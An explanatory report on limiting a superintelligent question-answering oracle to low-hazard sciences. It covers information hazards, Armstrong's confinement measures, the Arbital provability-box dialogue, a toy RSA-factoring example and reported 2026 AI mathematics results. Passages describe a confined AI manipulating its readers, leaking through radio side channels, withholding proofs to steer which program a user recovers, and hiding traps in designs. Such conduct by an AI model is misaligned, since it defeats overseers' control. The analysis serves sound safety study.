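# Restricting a superintelligent oracle to low-hazard sciences, and the value given up

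## What it means to restrict an oracle to low-hazard fields

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. The wiki entry *Oracle AI*, on the forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with suggesting the name. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines at length how people might control such a system. This report concerns superintelligent oracles, meaning ones far more capable than any human expert. Narrow oracles already exist, and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the pocket calculator as an example. That chapter compares the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. The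 oracle is attractive because it can affect the world only through a person, who can read an answer and decide not to act on it.

A superintelligent oracle that could help one person cure a disease could also help another spread one. One proposed remedy is field restriction, a rule that limits what the oracle may learn, be asked or answer to a list of fields thought to contain few dangerous answers. *From Superinelligence*, a set of reader's notes on Bostrom's book, lists "domain limited oracles" among the variants, with mathematics as the example. The open questions are whether anyone can separate such fields from the rest of science, and whether an oracle restricted to them could still change the world.

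### Manipulation and true answers

Most of the early literature is about the danger of an oracle with aims of its own. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's companion to the longer paper, treats social engineering as the oracle's most dangerous tool, because the oracle could use its answers to persuade, trick or tempt people into giving it more power. Its evidence is a set of role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI. His opponents stood to gain $10 if they kept him confined, and he talked his way out in three games of five. Five games are weak evidence of how often this would happen, but they show that a clever human can manage it, and a superintelligent system would presumably do better.

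Armstrong's countermeasures follow from that worry. Operators can limit the oracle's replies to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", reset it after each run, check a random sample of its answers afterwards, or put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. These measures guard against an oracle that might lie or scheme, but not against the harm that an honest oracle's correct answers could do. A user could ask how to make a nerve agent in a garage and get a correct reply even though the confinement held, the spot checks found no errors, and the other oracles agreed.

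One of Armstrong's arguments for oracles makes this second problem clearer. He argues that groups with opposed values would never agree on what goals a safe autonomous AI should have, but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The difference between Hitler and Gandhi, he says, is irrelevant to the design. An oracle that is safe in this sense would therefore serve Hitler as well as Gandhi. Armstrong grants in passing that owners could use an oracle destructively and that its answers might themselves be dangerous, then returns to the problem of confinement.

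Restricting an oracle's fields mainly addresses the harm people could do with true answers. It also gives some protection against manipulation, since an oracle that may only print proofs has fewer ways to persuade than one that may discuss politics. That protection is partial at best. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), which uses mathematics as its test case, warns that "domain-specific oracles" can still pose safety risks. Armstrong's list includes more direct tools against manipulation, so the case for restricting fields has to rest on reducing the misuse of true answers.

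The standard term for that danger is "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm. Several of Bostrom's subtypes matter for an oracle. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. A capable developer may need no more guidance than the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, or the news that somebody has built one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility among published facts, which helps an adversary who would otherwise have to search through countless ways of doing harm to find the best one.

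These distinctions count against some obvious half-measures. Limiting an oracle to one-word replies makes it less able to persuade, but a "yes" to the question of whether a certain kind of weapon would work is still an idea hazard. Letting the oracle discuss only published material would also help little, because it would excel at picking the dangerous item out of a vast literature.

### Dual-use density

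Knowledge is dual use when it serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. A great deal of knowledge is dual use to some degree, so anyone drawing up a list of permitted fields needs a way of comparing degrees. Dual-use density is how much serious harm a field's answers could enable, relative to how much good they do. To write this down, let b(a) be the good that comes of an answer a, and let h(a) be the harm it could enable multiplied by the chance that somebody goes on to do that harm. The density of a field F is then

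D(F) = Σ h(a) / Σ b(a),

where both sums run over the answers that people would actually seek. Filling in these sums for a real field would be guesswork, but the formula helps to show where a quick judgement goes wrong.

A hypothetical field has 1,001 answers, each of which does 1 unit of good. A thousand of them are harmless, but the last carries a 1 per cent chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe that does 1,000,000 units of harm. The whole field therefore does about 1,000 units of good and 10,000 units of expected harm, a density of about ten. Yet 99.9 per cent of its answers are harmless. An inspector who read a hundred of them at random would miss the dangerous one about nine times in ten, and would then reasonably report that the field was harmless.

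Users also don't choose their questions at random. Someone who wants to do harm will use the superintelligent system to look for the one answthat serves their purpose. The rarity of dangerous answers is therefore little reassurance, because the risk depends on how bad the worst one is and whether someone can get to it.

Even a correct figure for density doesn't show how the harm is spread across answers. In another field with the same density, every answer might carry about 10 units of expected harm. Blocking any single answer there would achieve almost nothing, so it makes sense to exclude the whole field. In the field with one terrible answer, blocking that answer removes all the harm and keeps nearly all the good, while banning the field would lose a thousand useful results to stop a single harmful one. But somebody must recognise the terrible answer beforehand, which may often be impossible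 when the oracle knows more than any expert. I think this is the best reason for excluding whole fields.

### Where the line can be drawn

Developers can draw the line at what the system learns, at which questions it accepts, or at which answers they let out.

Drawing the line at learning means removing the excluded fields from the training data, a practice known as data filtering. Some proposals go further and would train a model on science alone. Filtering leaves the model with no forbidden knowledge for a thief to extract or a change of policy to release, but a very capable system may work out what its makers left out. Similarly, Armstrong rates limits on an oracle's input as one of the less useful precautions, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question or fact it received, and people could not tell how much they had revealed. This argument is theoretical,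 with no experiment to support it, and is strongest for systems well beyond human ability. Weaker systems may not be able to recover the missing knowledge.

A filter on questions is easier to build, because it can be placed in front of a model trained across many fields. But a question's subject does not reliably indicate how the answer will be used. Fire services and someone planning to release a poison could both ask how fine particles drift over a city in a light wind, which is a question in atmospheric science. A user can also restate a forbidden problem in permitted terms. Refusals themselves can reveal information, since, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. The model also keeps its full capability, so whoever controls the oracle can regain access to it by switching the filter off.

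Screening answers can catch hazards that a filter on questions misses, such as a hazardous reply to an innocent question. But the judge has to understand both the answer and the harm it might enable, and human reviewers may not follow a superintelligent system's reasoning. *From Superinelligence* mentions an oracle that refuses whenever it predicts disastrous consequences, which makes the oracle itself the judge. This conflicts with data filtering, because a system that has never learned any virology would struggle to see that its result in chemistry would help someone build a virus. A separate, better-informed system could screen the answers, but then the developers would have to build and guard an AI with exactly the knowledge they meant to leave out.

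### The basic account of benefit and harm

Let A be the net value of answers in the permitted fields, B the benefit that answers in the excluded fields would bring, and H the expected harm from those excluded answers. An unrestricted oracle is worth A + B − H and a restricted one A, so restriction is better when H exceeds B.

Suppose B = 60 and H = 80 (these numbers are invented). The excluded fields would do 20 units more harm than good, so the restriction leaves the world 20 units better off. The value forgone is still 60 units of benefit, which might be vaccines and cures that people would otherwise have had.

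Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on the estimate of H, which is unreliable for rare catastrophes. An expected harm of 80 could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does 80,000 units of harm. If the true chance is one in two thousand, H falls to 40 and the same restriction makes the world 20 units worse off. Few people could justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other.

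B and H are also hard to separate. Bostrom notes that the biological research which could arm an attacker also leads to better preventive drugs and treatments, and a better understanding of where people are vulnerable. Excluding the field gives up these defences too, and the attacker may have other sources. More generally, he holds that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases no response, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and ignorance is dangerous too. He leaves open which cases those are. A superintelligent oracle is plausibly not one of them, since it would make dangerous results available much faster than human research does. But it would also produce beneficial results faster, and we can't tell from speed alone whether the benefits or the harms would grow more.

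The account makes two simplifications. It compares restriction only with having no controls, but an operator might instead vet users or block particular answers, and so keep some of the 60. It also assumes that the restriction is fully effective, although an answer from a permitted field may help someone reach a beneficial or harmful result in an excluded one.

The value of the permitted fields, A, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so whether a restriction is right doesn't depend on how valuable those fields are. A does affect whether the restricted oracle would be worth building and whether its owners would put up with the restriction for long.

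### What counts as transformative

The hope behind field restriction is that A could be large enough to be called "transformative". That usage goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

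This definition sets a very high bar, and Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter it think the bar is lower. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A series of prize-winning discoveries would fall far short of a change that large.

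Karnofsky's concept can include a restricted oracle, since he expressly allows for AI that speeds up particular, highly important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere. His more detailed definition gives three alternative ways to qualify, and a restricted oracle fits none of them neatly. The first is to be able to do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change, but an oracle would leave the laboratory work to people. The second is to be able to do the work behind most of the world's jobs or wages, which a system confined to a few sciences is unlikely to manage. The third covers technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, which Karnofsky contrasts with AI that speeds up research on something else, as a restricted oracle would. An oracle can meet the rough definition more easily, because that definition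 depends only on the size of the resulting change.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is harder to apply to fields that produce mainly knowledge. One of his illustrations is a speed-up of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution, but on Muehlhauser's measures the Scientific Revolution had a small effect compared with the industrial revolution. An oracle that settled every open problem in geometry might therefore count as transformative by Karnofsky's illustration but not by Muehlhauser's measures, at least until someone turned the theorems into technology. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four existing definitions, including Karnofsky's, and finds them all somewhat ambiguous. The comparison with the industrial revolution is still the most useful part of Karnofsky's definition, because anyone who uses it to call a field transformative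 has to say how the field's answers would reach ordinary life.

### Why mathematics, climate and proteins

The fields usually proposed for the list are pure mathematics, climate modelling and parts of structural biology. Theorems contain no instructions for making anything, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so users don't have to trust the oracle. The climate is so large and slow to change that few people could use it against an enemy, while better answers about it would benefit farmers, insurers and governments. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other molecules of life, is included more for its expected benefits, especially in medicine, than for its safety, so the proposal usually covers only parts of it. Describing an existing protein seems fairly safe, but it is less obvious that designing a new one is.

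All of these are judgements about what other people will later do with a field's results, and such judgements have failed before. A committee listing harmless sciences in 1930 might well have included atomic physics. Bostrom uses physics to illustrate what he calls a development hazard, the risk that progress in a field expands human capabilities in ways that turn out badly. Many physicists had entered the profession for the joy of discovery, and their basic work on quantum and particle physics laid the foundations of the atomic bomb. Bostrom cites the physicist Leo Szilard as someone who had seen the danger by 1933. Bostrom thinks that biology and biotechnology may now be in the position physics was in then. He also observes that scholars are likely to be biased in favour of their own fields. One policy he sketches would bring outsiders into decisions about which areas of knowledge to promote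 and which to leave alone, so that mathematicians, for example, would not be the only people judging whether mathematics is safe.

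## A machine that only says whether a theorem can be proved

The narrowest field restriction anyone has proposed would limit an oracle to saying whether a statement in pure mathematics has a proof. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue by Yudkowsky and other contributors to the website Arbital, arrives at this restriction. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The machine described at the end of the dialogue could help someone break a widely used form of encryption, and it could also help engineers make software more secure. One speaker accepts the machine as probably safe and then dismisses it as useless, but these uses show that neither judgement holds in general.

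### From the sealed chamber to a single bit

Alice, who opens the dialogue, thinks an AI that only answers questions is plainly safer than one that acts. Bob replies that this depends on giving it a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is difficult to define. He adds that an AI that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other superintelligent AIs, which he calls a pivotal achievement. He argues that an oracle would not be worth losing that chance if it were only 0.01 per cent safer than such a machine, or 99.9 per cent as hard to build. An oracle that wrote the code for the more powerful machine would be just as useful, but no easier to build safely.

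Alice then adds restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to send back answers. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the computer's circuits, which the AI might learn to control. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He says it could still manipulate the people who read its answers, and that it might deduce a great deal from its own code even if nobody told it about people. She limits each answer to a few bits (a bit is a single yes or no) and fixes the timing so that a delay cannot carry a message.

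Alice says that even a few bits could be valuable if people asked which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. But nobody could check the reply, and Bob fears that an AI with the wrong goals would use it to steer the future towards a hostile successor. Alice's last design therefore accepts only answers that a simple program can check. People choose a theorem in advance, the AI looks for a proof in ZF, and the proof goes to a verifier, which outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob concedes that the complete system "might actually work".

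The design gives much more protection against a false 1 than against a false 0. If the verifier has no bugs and the axioms are sound, even a hostile AI cannot obtain a 1 for a false statement. A 0 shows only that no valid proof arrived. The statement might be false, its proof might be too long to find, or the AI might have withheld the proof. Asking for a proof of the opposite statement often settles the matter, but some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the best-known case, the hypothesis that no infinity is larger than that of the integers but smaller than that of the real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the hypothesis cannot be disproved from the accepted axioms, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it cannot be proved from them.

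Such gaps also affect questions about computers. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson presents a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, with 7,918 internal states. It runs forever if a certain stronger theory is consistent, but the standard axioms are not enough to prove that it does. Adam Yedidia built the machine to have this property, and engineers' questions are much less likely to have answers that the axioms cannot prove.

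### The case for uselessness

Alice's first idea is to ask the box whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the box could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob thinks people say this kind of thing when they want their favourite work to sound pivotal. His example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety group where Yudkowsky works. Its researchers very rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and the few times they did, they were unsure for about a week whether it could be proved. If the box had existed from the start, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's field would be ahead by a week or a month.

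So Alice suggests letting the machine propose theorems too. It might show researchers the outline of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors which keep its aims. Bob thinks this makes the box dangerous again, because a machine that chooses what to prove has a rich output channel and many ways to influence the design of future AI. It could present a design with a correct theorem attached and a trap hidden in its decision-making. MIRI had already found several such traps, among them Pascal's Mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates an agent's choices.

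Arbital's *Oracle*, the parent entry, likewise concludes that people might be able to build the system safely, but the contributors cannot see how to save the world with it. According to the notes under the dialogue, anyone who proposes a restricted AI should explain concretely how they would use it, because the details will often show that the plan is either unsafe or not very useful.

That is good advice, but Bob's evidence that the machine would be useless is narrow, because it comes from one small group that works largely on finding the right definitions. A number theorist with a list of old conjectures would have plenty to ask, although an answer of just "1" would be disappointing, since much of what mathematicians want from a proof is its ideas. Bob also sets a very high standard, because a machine that falls far short of saving the world can still be very valuable.

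### What a very good puzzle solver could do

A reader comments on Arbital that the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good solver of satisfiability problems. Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether any combination of true and false values meets every condition on a list. For example, a host must invite Ann or Ben, must invite Cal if Ann is invited, and can't invite both Ben and Cal. Inviting Ann and Cal without Ben works. Three guests allow eight combinations, but 300 guests allow 2^300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Finding a guest list that works may take an impossibly long search, even though a proposed list can be checked in moments.

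Proofs have the same character. A programmer can write a satisfiability problem in which the true-or-false values encode a proof of up to, say, a million symbols and the conditions enforce the rules of logic. The problem has a solution exactly when the theorem has a proof within that length. Conversely, "this problem has a solution" is itself a theorem, and anyone who has the solution can turn it into a short proof. A machine that answers one kind of question could therefore be used to answer the other.

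The limit on proof length is essential. Without it, a perfect provability oracle could also determine whether any program will ever stop, as *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do that in every case. Even with the limit, the ideal box may be impossible to build. A solver that was fast on every satisfiability problem would show that P = NP. In *Floating in Platonic heaven*, Aaronson states P = NP as the existence of one procedure that settles any problem of size n within cn^k steps, for some fixed c and k. Most computer scientists think no such procedure exists. If they are right, even a superintelligent machine would fail on some questions, though it might still do well on many that matter in practice.

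The commenter prefers the comparison because satisfiability is more familiar to most people and closer to practice. Engineers already use satisfiability solvers to check chip designs and plan schedules. Someone replied that many readers will find it easier to imagine knowing that a theorem is true without seeing the proof. The more important exchange is about whether it matters that the box withholds the solution. One commenter argues that it does not, because a user can ask whether any solution starts with 1 and then work out each later digit the same way. Three hundred such steps would recover the whole guest list. The same method would recover a proof, so limiting each answer to one bit does not limit what a user can learn by asking enough questions.

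This also weakens Bob's claim that people would not know what to ask. A user can write down the theorem "There is a program of at most 10,000 bits that does this task" without knowing how the program works, and then recover the program by asking repeated questions. The user still has to define the task precisely, which is most of the difficulty for MIRI's problems.

A hostile AI would also regain some influence. Many programs might do the task, and the AI could prefer one with a hidden flaw. When the user asked whether a suitable program starts with 0, the AI could withhold the proof, then supply one when the user asked about 1. Every proof it supplied would be valid, yet the AI would have chosen the program. The commenter allows for this, saying that an AI that sometimes declines to answer "can cause trouble anyway". Alice's box is safest when people ask few questions and the true answers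 leave the AI nothing to choose between.

### Breaking a cipher with yes-or-no answers

Bob calls the box safe because a hostile AI could not escape from it or manipulate anyone through it. He doesn't consider what a hostile user could do with an honest AI. The encryption method RSA shows how serious that omission is.

To set up RSA, the owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N along with another number, e. Anyone can then encrypt a message, written as a number m, by computing

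c = m^e mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The owner recovers the message as m = c^d mod N, using a secret number d for which ed leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Working out d is easy for someone who knows p and q. Nobody has published a practical way to find them from a large N on an ordinary computer, and RSA relies on that difficulty.

In a toy version, p = 53 and q = 61, so N = 3,233. With e = 17, the secret number is d = 2,753, because 17 × 2,753 = 15 × 3,120 + 1, where 3,120 = 52 × 60. An attacker knows only 3,233 and 17. The smaller prime factor is at most the square root of N, which is a little under 57, so it lies between 2 and 56. The attacker repeatedly asks the box whether N has a divisor in the lower part of the remaining range, and each answer cuts the range roughly in half.

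| Does 3,233 have a divisor between 2 and… | Answer | Where the smaller factor must lie |
|---|---|---|
| 29? | No | 30 to 56 |
| 43? | No | 44 to 56 |
| 50? | No | 51 to 56 |
| 53? | Yes | 51 to 53 |
| 52? | No | 53 |

Five answers give 53, and dividing 3,233 by 53 gives 61. The attacker can now compute d and read every message sent to that key.

A real RSA key commonly has an N of 2,048 bits, the product of two 1,024-bit primes. The smaller prime is below 2^1024 and each answer halves the range, so about 1,024 answers will find it. That is 128 bytes, roughly the information in one short sentence. The attacker doesn't need to trust the AI, because a single division shows whether the final number is a factor. Instead of treating a missing proof as a "no", the attacker can ask whether it can be proved that N has no divisor in the range being tested. If that is true, the full list of N's prime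 factors, with evidence that each is prime, proves it, so the machine answers 1.

These are all questions in elementary number theory, and none looks hazardous by itself. An operator might refuse questions about divisors of very large numbers, but a user could rewrite them as satisfiability problems in which the divisor is much harder to spot. The thermite would hinder the attacker more, since every answer would require a new verifier. But a verifier is a simple program that could run on a cheap chip, and the key to a government's messages would be worth a thousand chips. A strict limit on the total number of answers would work better, because after 100 answers the attacker would still have about 2^924 candidates left.

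Someone who could ask more questions might do better to extract a method than a single key. If a fast factoring program exists and fits into a few thousand bits, a few thousand answers could reveal it, and it would then break every RSA key without further use of the box. Even a single answer of 1, confirming that such a program exists, would be an idea hazard, because code-breakers would learn from it that the search was worth the effort.

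The attack works only if the AI can factor N. Intelligence alone would not be enough if ordinary computers have no fast way to do this, and nobody has proved whether such a method exists. Pure mathematics has sometimes led to real attacks on ciphers, so it would be rash to assume that a superintelligent mathematician couldn't break RSA. Whether Alice's box is safe to give to the public therefore depends partly on an unsolved problem in mathematics, the field it is supposed to be safe to explore.

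### Proving that software works

Formal verification of software is a better use for the box than any Bob considers. It means proving theorems of the form "this program meets its specification." The people who want such a theorem proved know in advance what it is, and they have little need to read the proof, since a reliable 1 is enough for them. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* suggests formal verification as a job for oracles limited to mathematics, which might prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly.

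Formal verification is already possible without a superintelligence, but it takes a lot of work. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification. A kernel is the core program that controls what all the other programs on a computer may do, so a mistake there can expose everything else. The kernel had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, yet the proof took about twenty person-years. Most software is far larger and changes every few weeks. Even if it output only one bit at a time, an oracle that found such proofs in minutes could be of great benefit by extending the same assurance to banks, hospitals and power stations.

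A proof that a program meets its specification guarantees only what the specification requires. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must return a list in the right order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Real omissions are harder to notice. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware behaved correctly, and it did not cover secrets that leak through small differences in how long operations take. A proof that a program carries out RSA correctly would not protect against an attacker who had factored N.

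The box could also help people break into software. An attacker could ask whether some input of at most 1,000 bytes makes a program violate its specification, and then find that input with about 8,000 further questions. The program's owner could do the same and repair the fault. Owners have the advantage with new software because they can check it before releasing it. In the older software that most organisations run, an attacker may find a fault first, and many organisations are slow to install repairs.

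The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a much more ambitious version of this idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a programme to prove limits on the harm that an AI system could do in the physical world. AI helps experts build a mathematical model of the setting, such as an electricity grid, and define what would count as safe. A powerful AI that nobody has to trust then searches for a proof that the system under test will stay within those limits, for example that the probability of an injury is below a stated figure. A formally verified proof checker checks the proof. Alice's box divides the work in the same way, but here people get a working control system if the proof is valid, which is far more useful than a single bit.

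It is also a far richer output, so Bob's worry about hidden traps applies again. The proof rules out only the harms that the model can represent. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit the models, and proposes to start with systems that scientists already understand well and that are difficult because of how many parts they have, such as supply chains and mobile-phone networks. The plan sets targets and reports no results, so it is not yet evidence that the method works outside software. The seL4 proof is much stronger evidence, but it covers a few thousand lines of code whose behaviour people could define exactly.

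Dalrymple argues that rival developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, if the effort took less than 15 years and the systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the potential value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. The figures come from a simplified model of the rivals' choices, and different assumptions would change them. Still, they suggest that a heavily restricted AI might remain competitive with unrestricted AI while producing only a small fraction of the value.

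Dalrymple also sees a substantial risk that specifications will not account for everyone they affect, and the programme sets aside money for social scientists to study how groups should agree on them. More capable mathematics will not settle disagreements about what a specification should require. A checker will accept a valid proof that a weapon meets its designer's specification, just as it would accept one for a heart monitor.

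## OpenAI's 2026 release of mathematics from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published 722 manuscripts of new mathematics by an AI model that nobody outside the company could use. This is the nearest real example of an oracle whose answers are released in only one field, though the model is general-purpose and OpenAI restricted only what it published. OpenAI also released manuscripts, whereas the box in the Arbital dialogue releases a single bit for each theorem.

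### Why OpenAI kept the model

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the statement that accompanied the manuscripts, says the company is "working to responsibly release the model" because it wants scientists to have such tools. It gives no date and doesn't explain the wait. "Responsibly" may hint at dangerous abilities, but it may just as well refer to the testing before any launch. Axios's *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of a model named Astra in August and released Astra about a month later. Publishing a model's mathematics before releasing the model can therefore be an ordinary stage of a product launch, and it would be wrong to cite the October release of mathematics as a case of a company withholding a system because its answers were hazardous.

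OpenAI released the model's mathematical manuscripts but not the model itself. Its staff could ask the model about any subject, and the company's statement mentions no check of the manuscripts for hazardous content. Outsiders could not ask it anything, so those with bad intentions could not use it to search for a dangerous theorem. Even if the manuscripts never cause harm, that will be weak evidence about the safety of an oracle that takes mathematical questions from the public.

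It is also unclear who thought of the questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI came up with some of them, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. They suspect the model posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model was picking its own theorems, which Bob objected to in the Arbital dialogue.

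### The October manuscripts

The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot. The ratio of families to problems suggests that the model found something worth publishing about one time in eleven, but this is a rough estimate because one family may answer several problems and OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to release.

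The best-known claim concerns the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeta function equals zero only where the real part of its input is 1/2. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model's output includes a claimed proof of a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed any of these claims when OpenAI released them, and none is an attack on a cipher.

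About 42 per cent of the main results have a computer-checked proof in Lean, a figure Infobae was still reporting in late November. People have to find any mistakes in the rest, and the first serious one came to light within a day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, leaving 719, because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and stating assumptions more clearly.

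Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University would have preferred OpenAI to announce the formally verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

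### Formal proofs that nobody has read

OpenAI had followed Townsend's rule with the ten results of August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that each answered a question whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade, and that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's own prices. Staff and the model then wrote up the arguments, and the model translated them all into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no step marked as unproved.

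The next, much more famous result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and on 8 September OpenAI announced that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite after a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. Around 10,000 AI agents reached an answer in 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute described it as "apparently" solved and said that mathematicians still had to examine the proof, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice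 generate de un model AI*.

The Lean version should have made that examination easier, but on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, as the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, so the theorem is probably true. But Lean did not check the argument in the paper, and the proof it did check exists only as code.

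On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and handled each differently. The first is a proof about how waves spread out, which the company says also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about turning a thin needle around while sweeping out as little area as possible, and mathematicians had previously proved it in up to three dimensions. OpenAI posted the proof online for anyone to check and explain.

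The second result is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability problems like the guest list in the previous section. If there are n guests and each condition involves at most three of them, the hypothesis implies that for some fixed number δ above zero, no method can settle every such list in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. The model's proof, if correct, gives a method that takes fewer steps than that once n is large enough, however small δ is. Such a method would still fall well short of showing that P = NP. OpenAI published the work with a Lean proof and asked a group of experts to verify and explain it. The group includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

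OpenAI has not released the third proof, which is 1,147 pages long and is meant to show that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. This is the only mathematical answer OpenAI is known to have withheld, and the reason is that it may be wrong, not that readers might misuse it.

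The last of the year's large claims came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of the company's model, Claude. He says the method also proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the statement to a family of related functions. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). He released Lean code but no readable proof.

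Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people must check that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Two bodies that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics did so quickly, certifying both the statement and the proof of the original hypothesis on 21 November, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certificate does not cover the generalized version, for which the main evidence is still Alpöge's own check in Lean. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

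The certified proof is about 17 million lines long. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need nearly 600 days to finish it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said that no human fully understands it yet. Alpöge does not claim to understand it fully either, and warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

### Uses outside mathematics

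By early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a working application of any of these results outside mathematics and theoretical computer science. Axios suggested that AI's skill in mathematics could speed up medicine and engineering, and thezvi shared an AI-generated list of possible uses, including fusion research and portable body scanners.

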